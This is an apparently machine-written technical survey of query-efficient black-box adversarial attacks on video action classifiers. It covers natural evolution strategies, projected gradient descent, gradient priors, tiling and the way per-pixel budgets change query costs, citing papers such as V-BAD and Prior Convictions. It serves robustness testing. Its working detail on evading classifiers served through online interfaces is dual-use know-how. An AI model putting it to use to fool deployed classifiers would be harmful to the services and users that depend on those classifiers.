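# Query-efficient black-box adversarial attacks on video classifiers

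## Video classifiers, adversarial examples and access by query

A video classifier is a neural network that takes in a video and returns a label for what happens in it, such as "riding a bike" or "picking something up". Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixel values can make the network return a wrong label, even though a human viewer notices nothing odd. The altered video is called an adversarial example, and a method for finding one is an adversarial attack. A tester who has the network's weights can find one fairly easily, using calculus to work out which way to change each pixel value. In a black-box attack, the tester does not have the weights and instead submits a video, reads the answer, alters the video and submits it again. Each submission with its answer is one query, and a query-efficient attack needs few queries to produce a wrong label.

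Attacks on image classifiers came first, and the early attacks on video assumed full access to the model. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) introduced V-BAD, which they described as, to their knowledge, the first black-box attack framework for video. In *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, Li, Aich and colleagues (2021) also call it the first. Black-box attacks were hard to extend to video because of its size. On images, they already took around 10,000 queries for CIFAR-10, whose images are thumbnail-sized, and around 100,000 for the larger images of ImageNet. A video often has a hundred times as many pixel values as an image, and Jiang and colleagues estimated that the number of queries would generally grow by about the same factor.

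### From a video file to one label

A video is usually written as an array of size T × H × W × C, where T is the number of frames, H and W are the height and width of each frame in pixels, and C is the number of colour channels (three, for red, green and blue). Each entry is an intensity, which attack papers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, while a video of 32 such frames has about 4.8 million, and an attack may alter any of them.

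Few classifiers process a whole video at once. Software first picks a fixed number of frames, called a clip, and the network scores the clip. How much of the video a clip covers depends on the spacing of its frames. C3D, from *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014), takes 16 consecutive frames, which is 0.64 seconds of footage at 25 frames per second. TimeSformer, from *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021), takes only 8 frames but samples one in every 32, so its clip spans more than 200 frames, most of a ten-second video.

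A single clip can miss the action, so researchers commonly score several clips from a video and combine the results. Tran and colleagues averaged the predictions for ten clips drawn at random from the video. Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, spaced ten clips evenly along the video, took three square crops from each, and averaged the 30 resulting sets of class probabilities. Someone who sees only the final output can't see how the clips were chosen or combined. A single query may run the network 30 times and return one averaged score, and if the clips are chosen at random, the same video can score differently on two submissions.

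Attack papers often simplify the procedure. Jiang and colleagues classified snippets of 32 or 64 frames instead of whole videos. Their copy of the I3D network labelled 64.71% of Kinetics-400 test videos correctly, against 71.1% in the original whole-video test in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017). Jiang and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the missing frames. The classifier under attack can therefore be somewhat weaker than the one whose accuracy people usually quote.

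### What each model family does with time

The oldest approach treats a video as an unordered set of images. The temporal segment network (TSN), described in *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2017), cuts the video into equal segments and takes one short snippet from each, which in the plain colour version is a single frame. It runs the same image network on every snippet and combines the class scores, typically by averaging. This takes little compute and covers the whole video. But averaging ignores the order of the frames, so playing them backwards gives the same score. Carreira and Zisserman point out that a model which pools its per-frame predictions cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it.

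One fix is to keep the image network and add a recurrent layer on top, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries a stored state from frame to frame. *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (2014) is an early example. Frame order now affects the output, but the recurrent layer receives only the image network's summary of each frame, which may already have lost fine movement inside the frames.

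Three-dimensional (3D) convolution processes time as well as space from the first layer. An ordinary convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the height and width of a picture. Given a stack of frames, it merges them into a single flat output at the first layer, which loses their timing. A 3D filter also slides along time, so its output keeps a time axis. C3D has eight layers of such filters, each 3 × 3 × 3. I3D starts from a trained image network and "inflates" it by copying each two-dimensional filter N times along the time axis and dividing the weights by N, so that a video of one frozen frame produces the same response as the picture did. Training on real video then adjusts the filters to respond to motion. The full I3D system adds a second network that reads optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, but Jiang and colleagues attacked only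 the part that reads colour frames.

SlowFast runs two 3D networks side by side on the same clip, which is 64 frames long in the standard example from Feichtenhofer and colleagues. The slow pathway uses 4 of those frames and has most of the capacity, for recognising objects and scenes. The fast pathway uses 32 frames to follow motion. It has an eighth as many channels as the slow pathway and accounts for only about a fifth of the computation.

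Video transformers use attention instead of convolution. TimeSformer cuts each frame into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and combines information across patches through attention, a weighted comparison whose weights the network learns. Eight frames of 224 × 224 pixels contain 1,568 patches, and comparing each with all of them takes a lot of computation. Bertasius and colleagues therefore split the step in two. The model first compares each patch with those at the same position in other frames, then with those in its own frame, which reduces the comparisons per patch from 1,569 to 206.

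All these families are still used in robustness tests. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) include 30 models, from C3D and TSN to recent transformers, in *VCR-Bench*, a common framework for testing the robustness of video models. They suggest from their results that robustness depends less on whether a model is convolutional or a transformer than on how it aggregates evidence across frames. They base this on averages over several attacks on 100 videos, so perhaps it is only a hypothesis for now.

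### The datasets, and whether they need motion at all

Five public datasets recur in this literature. The figures below come from the survey *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), except those for Jester, which come from *The Jester Dataset* (Materzynska, Berger and colleagues).

| Dataset | Videos | Classes | Typical length | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
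| UCF-101 | 13,320 | 101 | about 6 s | Human actions from YouTube; scene and objects often suffice |
| HMDB-51 | 6,849 | 51 | about 5 s | Human movement, mostly from films |
| Kinetics-400 | about 260,000 for training and validation | 400 | 10 s | Human actions at scale; appearance does most of the work |
| Jester | 148,092 | 27 | 3 s | Hand gestures that differ in their motion |
| Something-Something V2 | 220,847 | 174 | 2–6 s | Handling of everyday objects, where order and direction decide the class |

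On UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 a single frame often gives the answer away. A network that finds a cricket pitch can guess "cricket bowling" without any information about movement. The builders of Something-Something set out to prevent this. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, gave crowd workers templates such as "picking something up" and had them film the action with objects of their own choice, so the object says little about the class. In Jester, "pushing hand in" and "pushing hand out" share most of their frames. (Five of its gestures, "thumb up" among them, are static, and one frame is enough for those.)

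Information over time improves accuracy much more on Something-Something V2 than on Kinetics-400. When Bertasius and colleagues restricted TimeSformer to attention within single frames, it scored 76.9% on Kinetics-400, compared with 78.0% with attention over time. On Something-Something V2, it scored 36.6%, compared with 59.5%. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in the models trained for its attack experiments, where I3D beat a frame-averaging TSN by about one percentage point on Kinetics-400 and by fifteen on Something-Something V2. An attack result on Kinetics-400 alone is therefore weak evidence about a classifier's use of motion, since the classifier may hardly use motion on that dataset.

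### Budgets, goals and levels of access

Any classifier will err if the tester replaces the video with a different one, so an attack needs a limit on the change, called the perturbation budget. The papers on video mostly measure the change with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. For an original video $x$, an altered one $x_{\text{adv}}$ and a budget $\epsilon$, the condition is $\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. On the 0-to-1 scale, the common budgets of 0.03 and 0.05 correspond to about 8 and 13 steps out of the 255 in an ordinary video file. The budget does not limit how many values may change, and usually nearly all of them do.

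An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce the one class the tester chose beforehand, which is far harder. Against I3D on UCF-101, with the same budget of 0.05, V-BAD took an average of 3,642 queries for an untargeted success and 60,687 for a targeted one.

How much the tester knows about the classifier matters just as much. With white-box access, the tester has the architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. With score-based access, the tester sees only the classifier's outputs, each of which includes a probability or a logit (the raw class score before the network converts scores into probabilities). With label-only access, the tester sees only the predicted class. Score-based access provides much more information than label-only access because a small change to the video slightly changes the probability, while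 the label changes only when the video crosses into another class. Most small probes of a label-only classifier therefore return no information.

Score-based access also varies in how much the classifier reveals. Jiang and colleagues assume that it returns only the top class and that class's probability. In a targeted attack, the attacker can then see the target class's score only while that class ranks first, so they start from a video of the target class and move it towards the original. Zhang and colleagues use a loss that compares the two highest logits, which requires two scores per query. The term "black-box" does not by itself specify which outputs the attacker can see. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who collects predicted labels, but their method computes the small difference in loss between two nearly identical videos, which in practice requires scores.

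A tester without the target's weights can also attack a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and hope that the resulting adversarial examples fool the target too. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes query-based methods as more widely adopted than this transfer approach, but still resource-intensive because video has so many dimensions. V-BAD combines the two approaches.

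### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks share one outer loop, projected gradient descent (PGD), which comes from the white-box setting. Let $L$ be a loss that is high when the classifier is confident in the true class. The gradient $g$ lists, for every pixel value, how fast $L$ rises as that value rises. Each step moves every value a fixed distance $h$ in the direction that lowers the loss, then pulls back anything that has left the budget:

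$$x^{(i)} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^{(i-1)} - h \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.025 for untargeted attacks. With these settings, a pixel value that was 0.500 in the original video might be 0.525 after one step. If its gradient is then −2.0, raising the value lowers the loss, so the next step takes it to 0.550. That is 0.050 from the original, which exceeds the budget, so clipping brings it back to 0.530. A second value that was 0.200 in the original might be 0.225 after one step. If its gradient is then +0.001, the next step returns it to 0.200. Both values move by 0.025 before clipping, although the first gradient is two thousand times larger in magnitude.

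The method uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it can work with a poor gradient. A small enough step lowers the loss as long as the values with the right sign outweigh those with the wrong sign, each weighted by the size of its true gradient. A black-box attack uses the same loop but replaces the exact $g$ with an estimate from queries.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues for using PGD as the standard test for defences because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, so an attack that uses them well represents most of what an adversary could do in practice. PGD has since become the standard benchmark for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

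### Why test through queries, and what to settle first

White-box PGD is stronger and more efficient than black-box attacks, but it requires the model's weights, which the tester often doesn't have. In these cases, the model sits behind an online interface, and the tester wants to know what an outsider could do to it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds to this setting a defender who watches the sequence of incoming queries for signs of an attack. Most robustness measurements on video leave out this defender, so they describe only the classifier, not the service around it.

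The other reason applies even to someone who owns the model. Some defences make gradients useless without making the classifier much harder to fool. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds values, and the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that an attack that ignores preprocessing, randomness or temporal smoothing can make a model look more robust than it is. A query attack uses only the classifier's outputs, so a missing gradient does not stop it. Normally it should do worse than a white-box attack, because the white-box tester knows strictly more, and the models in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tended to resist attacks without gradient access better. If a query attack does better than a white-box attack on a defended model under the same budget, the white-box attack was probably broken.

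*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, specifies an attack by its goal, the changes it may make and the knowledge it has. A query attack also needs a query limit, and the tester should settle all four before sending the first query. Published limits vary. Jiang and colleagues allowed a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 300,000 queries for all attacks. Zhang and colleagues allowed 0.03 and 60,000 queries for untargeted attacks, and 0.05 and 200,000 for targeted ones. Video also requires choices that images do not, such as clip length, frame spacing and how to combine clip scores.

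The success rate (SR) is the share of attacked videos for which the attack succeeds within the budget and the query limit. SR differs from the drop in accuracy because the attacked videos are normally ones that the classifier already got right. In *VCR-Bench*, the model UniFormerV2 classifies 86.73% of clean videos correctly and attacks on it succeed 68.89% of the time, so 26.98% of all videos are still classified correctly after the attack. TAdaFormer classifies fewer clean videos correctly, 79.96%, but attacks on it succeed only 49.50% of the time, so 40.38% of all videos are still classified correctly.

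Papers define the average number of queries (ANQ) per video differently. Jiang and colleagues average over successful attacks only, while Zhang and colleagues also include failed attacks, counting each at the full query limit. If an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 videos with 5,000 queries each and fails on the other ten at a limit of 60,000, its ANQ is 5,000 by the first definition and 10,500 by the second.

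## Estimating a gradient from queries and what it costs

Projected gradient descent needs the gradient $g$ at every step, but a tester with score-based access can only query the loss at points they choose. Zeroth-order optimisation suits this situation because it searches for good inputs to a function using only the function's values. Researchers have estimated gradients from differences between function values since the 1950s and have studied random search directions since the 1960s, according to *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* (2026). These methods work on video without change, but the number of queries they need tends to grow with $d$, the number of pixel values in the clip.

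### One pixel value at a time

The oldest method, finite differences, measures one slope per query. The tester raises a single pixel value by a small amount $\delta$, submits the video, and divides the change in loss by $\delta$:

$$g_k \approx \frac{L(x+\delta e_k)-L(x)}{\delta}$$

Here $e_k$ is an array of the video's shape that is 1 at pixel value $k$ and 0 everywhere else. If raising one value by 0.001 takes the loss from 2.3000 to 2.2996, the slope for that value is −0.4. The unaltered video needs only one query, so the full gradient takes $d + 1$ queries. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives the total for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values, as 268,204 queries. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels would need 4,816,897, and the attack needs a new gradient after each step.

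The probe $\delta$ should be small, but large enough to change the reported score. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that the error is at most half of $\delta$ times a bound on the function's curvature, so a smaller probe helps as long as the arithmetic is exact. In practice, services round the scores they return. If a service reports probabilities to four decimal places, a probe that moves the probability by 0.00001 will usually show no change.

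An attack can work with a much less accurate gradient than this. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues used the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates, chose the other signs at random, and took one signed step of 0.05. The classifier then misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

### Random directions in antithetic pairs

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change every pixel value at once. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied the method to adversarial attacks. The tester first draws a search direction $u$, a noise pattern of the video's shape with every entry taken from a standard normal distribution. They then submit two videos, $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$, where $\sigma$ is a small number. Two queries that probe the same direction forwards and backwards are an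 antithetic pair. The difference between the two losses, divided by $2\sigma$, is the slope along $u$. The tester multiplies $u$ by that slope, repeats with fresh noise, and averages over $n$ pairs:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

Suppose a "video" had only two pixel values and its true gradient were (3, −1). The first random direction is $u$ = (0.5, −1.2). With $\sigma$ = 0.001, the losses at $+\sigma u$ and $-\sigma u$ from the current video differ by 0.0054. Dividing by $2\sigma$ gives a slope of 2.7, and multiplying the slope by $u$ gives a contribution of (1.35, −3.24). The second direction, (1.1, 0.4), has a slope of 2.9 and contributes (3.19, 1.16). The average of the two contributions is (2.27, −1.04), which points about 6° away from the true gradient. Two directions were enough in this two-dimensional example, but a real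 clip has millions of dimensions, and a tester can perhaps query only fifty directions per step.

The estimate is right on average because the slope along $u$ is the inner product of $g$ and $u$, and averaging $(g \cdot u)\,u$ over standard normal noise gives back $g$. The second query of the pair reduces two sources of error. If the tester weighted each $u$ by a single loss value, most of the weight would be $L(x)$, which is the same for every direction and gives no information about the slope. Subtracting the second loss from the first removes $L(x)$. It also cancels most of the effect of curvature, which changes the loss by about the same amount on both sides of $x$.

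Another variant compares every $x + \sigma u$ with one shared query of $x$, so $n$ directions need $n + 1$ queries instead of $2n$, but the effects of curvature no longer cancel. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) tested both versions against three ImageNet classifiers in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*. The shared-baseline version needed 24% to 31% fewer queries and succeeded slightly more often, so querying in pairs may not be worthwhile when the loss is smooth near $x$.

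NES made targeted attacks on images practical. With a perturbation limit of 0.05 and access to all class probabilities, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 99.2% of ImageNet images with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only the top class and its probability, the median rose to 49,624.

### How closely n random directions follow the gradient

Cosine similarity to the true gradient is the usual measure of an estimate's quality. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

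The cosine that random directions reach follows from a symmetry argument. Scale the true gradient to length 1. In any set of perpendicular axes its $d$ squared coordinates sum to 1. If the axes point in random directions, no coordinate has a reason to be larger than another, so each squared coordinate averages $1/d$. Now let the first $n$ axes be the search directions. The tester learns the gradient's coordinates along these $n$ axes and nothing about the rest, so the best available estimate is the gradient's projection onto the space they span. The projection has an average squared length of $n/d$, and the cosine between a unit vector and its projection is simply the projection's length. Hence

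$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{n/d}$$

Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove that the expected squared cosine is exactly $n/d$ for perpendicular directions. NES draws its directions independently, so they are only nearly perpendicular. For independent directions of equal length, the general formula of Cheng, Dong and colleagues reduces to $n/(d+n-1)$, which is almost equal to $n/d$ when $n$ is 48 and $d$ is in the millions.

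| Input | $d$ | Cosine from 48 pairs | Pairs needed for a cosine of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.0179 | 1,505 |
| 16 frames, 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 0.0089 | 6,021 |
| 32 frames, 224 × 224 | 4,816,896 | 0.0032 | 48,169 |

Processing the answers differently won't help. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues treat each pair as one linear equation in $d$ unknowns and argue that NES nearly matches the least-squares solution, which is optimal if nothing is known about the gradient beforehand. Their proven bound is too loose to establish this at image size, since for 100 queries it allows a difference of 1.25 times the squared gradient norm in a quantity that cannot exceed the squared norm itself. The exact formula above does establish it. They also considered compressive sensing, which can recover a signal from few measurements if the signal is sparse, meaning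 that most of its entries are close to zero in some basis. The gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images were not sparse in any of the three bases they tried.

A published measurement on video agrees with the rule. Jiang and colleagues ran plain pixel-wise NES as a baseline for V-BAD, with 96 queries (48 antithetic pairs) per estimate. On 32-frame clips from UCF-101, the average cosine with the true gradient was 0.00303, and the rule gives 0.00316. Jiang and colleagues do not make this comparison or state their frame size. The rule's value assumes frames of 224 × 224, the size of the centre crops on which Carreira and Zisserman tested the original I3D. Frames of 112 × 112 would give 0.0063, twice the measured value, so the larger size fits much better. But if the measurement is used to choose the frame size, it can't also be an independent test of the rule.

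Two effects could explain the small shortfall. Jiang and colleagues replace each loss with a value based on its rank among the 96, which discards some information. If the replacement is linear in rank, it should reduce the cosine by about 2%. The mean cosine is also slightly lower than the root-mean-square value that the rule gives. Together, these effects lower the prediction to about 0.0031.

A second, weaker check comes from Li and colleagues, who measured cosines of roughly 0.0009 to 0.0011 for unrestricted noise on 16-frame clips. A single random direction would average 0.00103 if their frames were 112 × 112.

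### What convergence theory adds

Standard theorems show how many more steps optimization takes when the gradient estimate is this inaccurate. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) study methods that use two function values per step instead of a gradient. After $k$ steps, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ with gradients and like $\sqrt{d/k}$ with two function values, so the two-value method needs about $d$ times as many steps to reach the same error. They also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method restricted to function values does better, apart from constant or logarithmic factors.

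Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that, for smooth convex functions, the guaranteed progress of a step is proportional to the squared cosine, so it grows with $n/d$. Doubling the directions per step halves the number of steps and leaves the total number of queries unchanged. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for training neural networks in which the error also falls with the square root of the number of directions and rises with dimension. *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026) likewise finds that a one-direction estimate is less efficient than an exact gradient by a factor of order $d$.

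The factor of $d$ applies to uniformly random directions. *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (2026) removes it from the bound by learning which directions to sample, but the lemma assumes that the sampling is aligned with the true gradient from the start. A tester who already had that alignment would have little need for the queries. Still, the result shows that a tester can save queries by knowing something about the gradient before making the next one.

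These theorems describe how many queries it takes, in the worst case, to approach the minimum of a convex function. If they applied directly to attacks, a 32-frame clip would need about 18 times as many queries as an Inception-v3 image, which would put video attacks out of reach. But an attack stops as soon as the label changes, and it works under a cap on each pixel value, so the number of queries it needs differs considerably from this estimate.

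### Carrying the estimate from one step to the next

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas et al.) tested whether this is wasteful by running NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and comparing the true gradients at successive steps. The cosine between them was typically about 0.9, so the last gradient is a very good guess at the next one. The paper calls this a time-dependent prior.

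Their attack keeps a running gradient estimate $v$, which starts at zero. In each round the tester draws one search direction $u$ and forms two slightly different candidates, $v + \delta u$ and $v - \delta u$. They move the video a small distance $\tau$ along each candidate, query both results, and push $v$ towards whichever candidate raised the loss more:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L\big(x+\tau(v+\delta u)\big)-L\big(x+\tau(v-\delta u)\big)}{\tau\delta}\,u$$

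The attack then moves the video by the usual signed step against $v$ and carries $v$ over to the next round, which starts from the new video. Each round uses two queries, whereas the NES baseline of Ilyas and colleagues used 100 per step under a pixel cap. The formula follows the earlier sign convention, in which the attack lowers $L$. For a pixel cap, Ilyas and colleagues use a multiplicative update that keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues use the same two-query scheme on video and change only how they draw $u$.

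To first order, the contribution of $v$ cancels between the two queries and the update reduces to $2\eta\,(g \cdot u)\,u$, an ordinary NES term. The running estimate is therefore a sum of the NES terms from all rounds so far, with the older ones measured at slightly different videos.

A lemma from Cheng, Wu and Zhu can be used to estimate roughly how much reusing the old gradient estimate helps. If the old estimate has squared cosine $D$ with the current gradient, then combining it optimally with $n$ fresh directions raises the squared cosine to $D + \frac{n}{d-1}(1-D)$ and takes one extra query. Suppose successive gradients have a cosine of 0.9 and the gradient turns in ways unrelated to the estimate. Each step then multiplies the old estimate's squared cosine by 0.81. The fresh directions offset this loss when the squared cosine reaches about $5.3\,n/d$, so reusing the estimate helps about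 as much as querying five times as many directions, and it makes the cosine about 2.3 times as large. With smaller steps, the gradient turns less and old estimates stay useful for longer.

The measured gains are real but uneven. *Prior Convictions* reports these results for Inception-v3 under a pixel cap, on 10,000 images with a limit of 10,000 queries each:

| Attack | Average queries, successes only | Failed attacks | Average queries on images NES solved |
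|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Running estimate | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Running estimate with tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

On the images where the two methods could be compared, the running estimate took 30% fewer queries than NES. The first column shows no saving because the running estimate also solved many harder images that NES gave up on, and those raised its average. Cheng, Dong and colleagues reran the comparison under an L2 budget, which caps the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. By itself, the running estimate had a lower success rate than NES on all three of their classifiers and needed more queries on one of them. With tiles added, it used at most about half as many queries as NES on all three.

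### Tiles, and what a smaller search space buys

The tiles rely on a second regularity. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and in *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues found that neighbouring entries of the gradient are too. When they replaced each square block of a gradient with its average, the result still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the original, even for large blocks. The attack can therefore estimate one number per block and colour channel and use it for every pixel in the block. Their blocks of 6 × 6 pixels reduce the number of unknowns 36-fold.

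On a 32-frame clip at 224 × 224, the same tiles would leave about 134,000 unknowns, nearly as many as an untiled image of that size has. The clip could then take about as many queries to attack as the image, depending on how much of the gradient the tiles can represent.

Let the search directions come from a subspace with $M$ dimensions, and let $\rho$ be the length of the gradient's projection onto that subspace as a share of the gradient's full length. Every slope the tester measures depends only on this projection, since the rest of the gradient is at right angles to every direction they try. Within the subspace the earlier rule applies with $M$ in place of $d$, so the estimate has a cosine of $\sqrt{n/M}$ with the projection. The projection has a cosine of $\rho$ with the full gradient. The two multiply:

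$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \rho\,\sqrt{n/M}$$

The general formula in Cheng, Dong and colleagues gives the same result, with a squared cosine of $\rho^2 n/(M+n-1)$.

A random subspace of $M$ dimensions holds a share of about $\sqrt{M/d}$ of the gradient's length, by the same symmetry argument as before. Substituting this for $\rho$ cancels $M$ and leaves a cosine of $\sqrt{n/d}$, so the tester gains nothing. Shrinking the search space helps only if $\rho^2 > M/d$, meaning that the smaller space holds more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same dimension would. For 6 × 6 tiles, the break-even share is one sixth, so the cosine would triple if the tiles held half the gradient's length.

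An ablation by Jiang and colleagues comes close to testing the random case. They filled the patches with random signs in a variant of V-BAD that assigns a single weight to each patch of a frame. With 64 patches per frame and 32 frames, the search space had 2,048 dimensions, while the clip has over 2,000 times as many pixel values. On UCF-101, this variant needed an average of 107,499 queries and succeeded on 95% of videos. Pixel-wise NES needed 104,986 and succeeded on 96% in a targeted attack on I3D. The first result comes from a subset of 20 classes, so it is partly luck that the results are so close, but a saving near 2,000-fold would still have been obvious.

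Image tiles beat the break-even point, though by less than the reduction in dimensions suggests. Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested random directions with and without restricting them to a tile-like subspace of 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 dimensions. The restriction cut average queries from 1,309 to 910 on Inception-v3, from 749 to 372 on VGG-16 and from 673 to 429 on ResNet-50. If the gradient had been entirely inside the subspace, the squared cosine on Inception-v3 would have risen about 36-fold. Either much of the gradient lies outside the subspace or query counts follow the squared cosine only loosely, and probably both are true.

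A small subspace also limits the cosine to at most $\rho$, however many queries the tester makes, because no combination of directions inside the subspace can reach the part of the gradient outside it. Cheng, Wu and Zhu note that restricting the search this way gives up the guarantee of reaching the optimum. Perturbing only selected frames restricts the search in the same way, so the same test applies.

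### What a cap on each pixel value changes

The attack can still work on a 32-frame clip, even though the cosine is very small, because of the shape of the perturbation budget. The argument below is a first-order estimate, not a published theorem.

Take one signed step that uses the whole budget, so that every pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$. The step's L2 length (the ordinary straight-line length) is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, because $d$ values each move by $\epsilon$. Its cosine with the downhill direction is about $0.8\sqrt{n/d}$. The factor 0.8 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the loss from keeping only the signs of a very noisy estimate. To first order, the fall in the loss is the step's length times this cosine times the gradient's L2 norm:

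$$\Delta L \approx -\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}\cdot 0.8\sqrt{n/d}\cdot\|g\|_2 = -\,0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2$$

The drop in loss from one step does not depend on the input's dimension. A larger video makes the gradient estimate less accurate, but the per-pixel limit $\epsilon$ also allows a longer step, and the two effects cancel exactly. With $\epsilon$ = 0.05 and 48 query pairs, the loss falls by about 0.28 times the gradient norm for both images and videos.

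An L2 budget has no such compensation. If the step's total length is at most $R$, the loss falls by about $R\sqrt{n/d}\,\|g\|_2$, so the number of directions $n$ must grow in proportion to $d$ to keep the effect constant. Query counts from L2 attacks on images are therefore a poor guide to how many queries a pixel-capped attack on video will need, and vice versa.

Remembering old estimates also helps partly because of the $\sqrt{n}$. If the gradient stays constant, five steps of 0.01, each using only its own 50 pairs, together lower the loss as much as a single step of 0.05 based on 50 pairs. If the tester instead pools all 250 pairs before choosing the signs, the same total movement lowers the loss $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as much.

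The cancellation holds only if the gradient norm stays the same as the input grows, but the norm can shrink for ordinary reasons. Suppose a classifier scores $T$ frames separately and averages the scores. Each frame's part of the gradient is then $1/T$ of what it would be if the frame stood alone. If the frames are about equally sensitive, the full gradient's norm is $\sqrt{T}\cdot\frac{1}{T} = 1/\sqrt{T}$ times the single-frame norm. The loss change shrinks by the same factor, so the tester needs $T$ times as many queries to restore it. Finer resolution can have a similar effect by spreading the same sensitivity over more pixels.

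Averaging over frames barely affects a white-box attacker, who knows the gradient's true signs. A full step along them lowers the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Each frame contributes $1/T$ of its single-frame amount, so the total over $T$ frames stays the same. Attacking a classifier that averages over 32 frames could therefore take 32 times as many queries as attacking its single-frame version, even if the classifier is no more robust to someone who has the weights. Unless this effect is ruled out, a high query count may reflect averaging rather than robustness.

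### Where the linear estimate fails

This analysis treats the loss as linear over the whole perturbation budget. For a 32-frame clip with a per-pixel cap of $\epsilon = 0.05$, a full signed step has a Euclidean length of about 110, and the gradient is unlikely to stay the same over that distance. Curvature can also make the result depend on dimension again. When the signs are nearly random, the change in loss includes a second-order term of about $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ times the sum of the loss's curvatures along the pixel axes. That sum has $d$ terms, while the first-order gain does not grow with $d$. If only a few directions are strongly curved, the sum stays modest. *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* cites work on functions of this kind, where the number of queries depends on an effective dimension well below $d$. Taking many small steps and estimating the gradient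 again after each one reduces the problem.

Probes have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A noise pattern with $\sigma$ = 0.001 moves a 224 × 224 image by a distance of about 0.4, but it moves the 32-frame clip by 2.2. An attacker who copies $\sigma$ from an image attack therefore measures slopes over more than five times the distance. Reducing $\sigma$ fixes this until rounding interferes. Jiang and colleagues used 0.001 for untargeted V-BAD attacks and 0.000001 for targeted ones, where a larger probe might move the target class out of first place. Probes that small need unrounded inputs and scores. Saving the video in an ordinary file, which stores pixel values in steps of about 0.004, would erase them.

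The slope can also be almost zero. When a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9999, that probability barely changes with the input, and most probes return differences too small to use. The slope is much larger near the decision boundary, so a budget based on the gradient at the original video may overstate the number of queries needed. The $\sqrt{n}$ growth must stop as $n$ approaches $d$, because the signs are then nearly all correct and the loss cannot fall by more than the white-box amount.

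V-BAD's targeted attacks averaged 34,000 to 84,000 queries, which Jiang and colleagues describe as similar to black-box attacks on images, even though videos are much larger inputs. V-BAD starts from the gradients of image models, so we can't tell from its results whether the dimension cancels out of the query count. The pixel-wise NES baseline in the same paper is a better test because it doesn't use those gradients. Against I3D, it averaged between 62,744 and 104,986 queries per targeted success, depending on the dataset. Against an image network with an LSTM on top, it averaged up to 159,723, and on UCF-101 it succeeded only 60.4% of the time.

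The closest image result is for NES on ImageNet, which needed a median of 49,624 queries with the same budget of 0.05 and the same access to only the top class's score. Assuming frames of 224 × 224, the clips given to I3D had 18 to 36 times as many pixel values as those images, but the query counts were only 1.3 to 2.1 times as high. The comparison is rough because it compares a mean with a median, involves different datasets and networks, and leaves out failed attacks. These differences might change the ratio of query counts by a factor of two or three, but are very unlikely to change it by a factor of 18.

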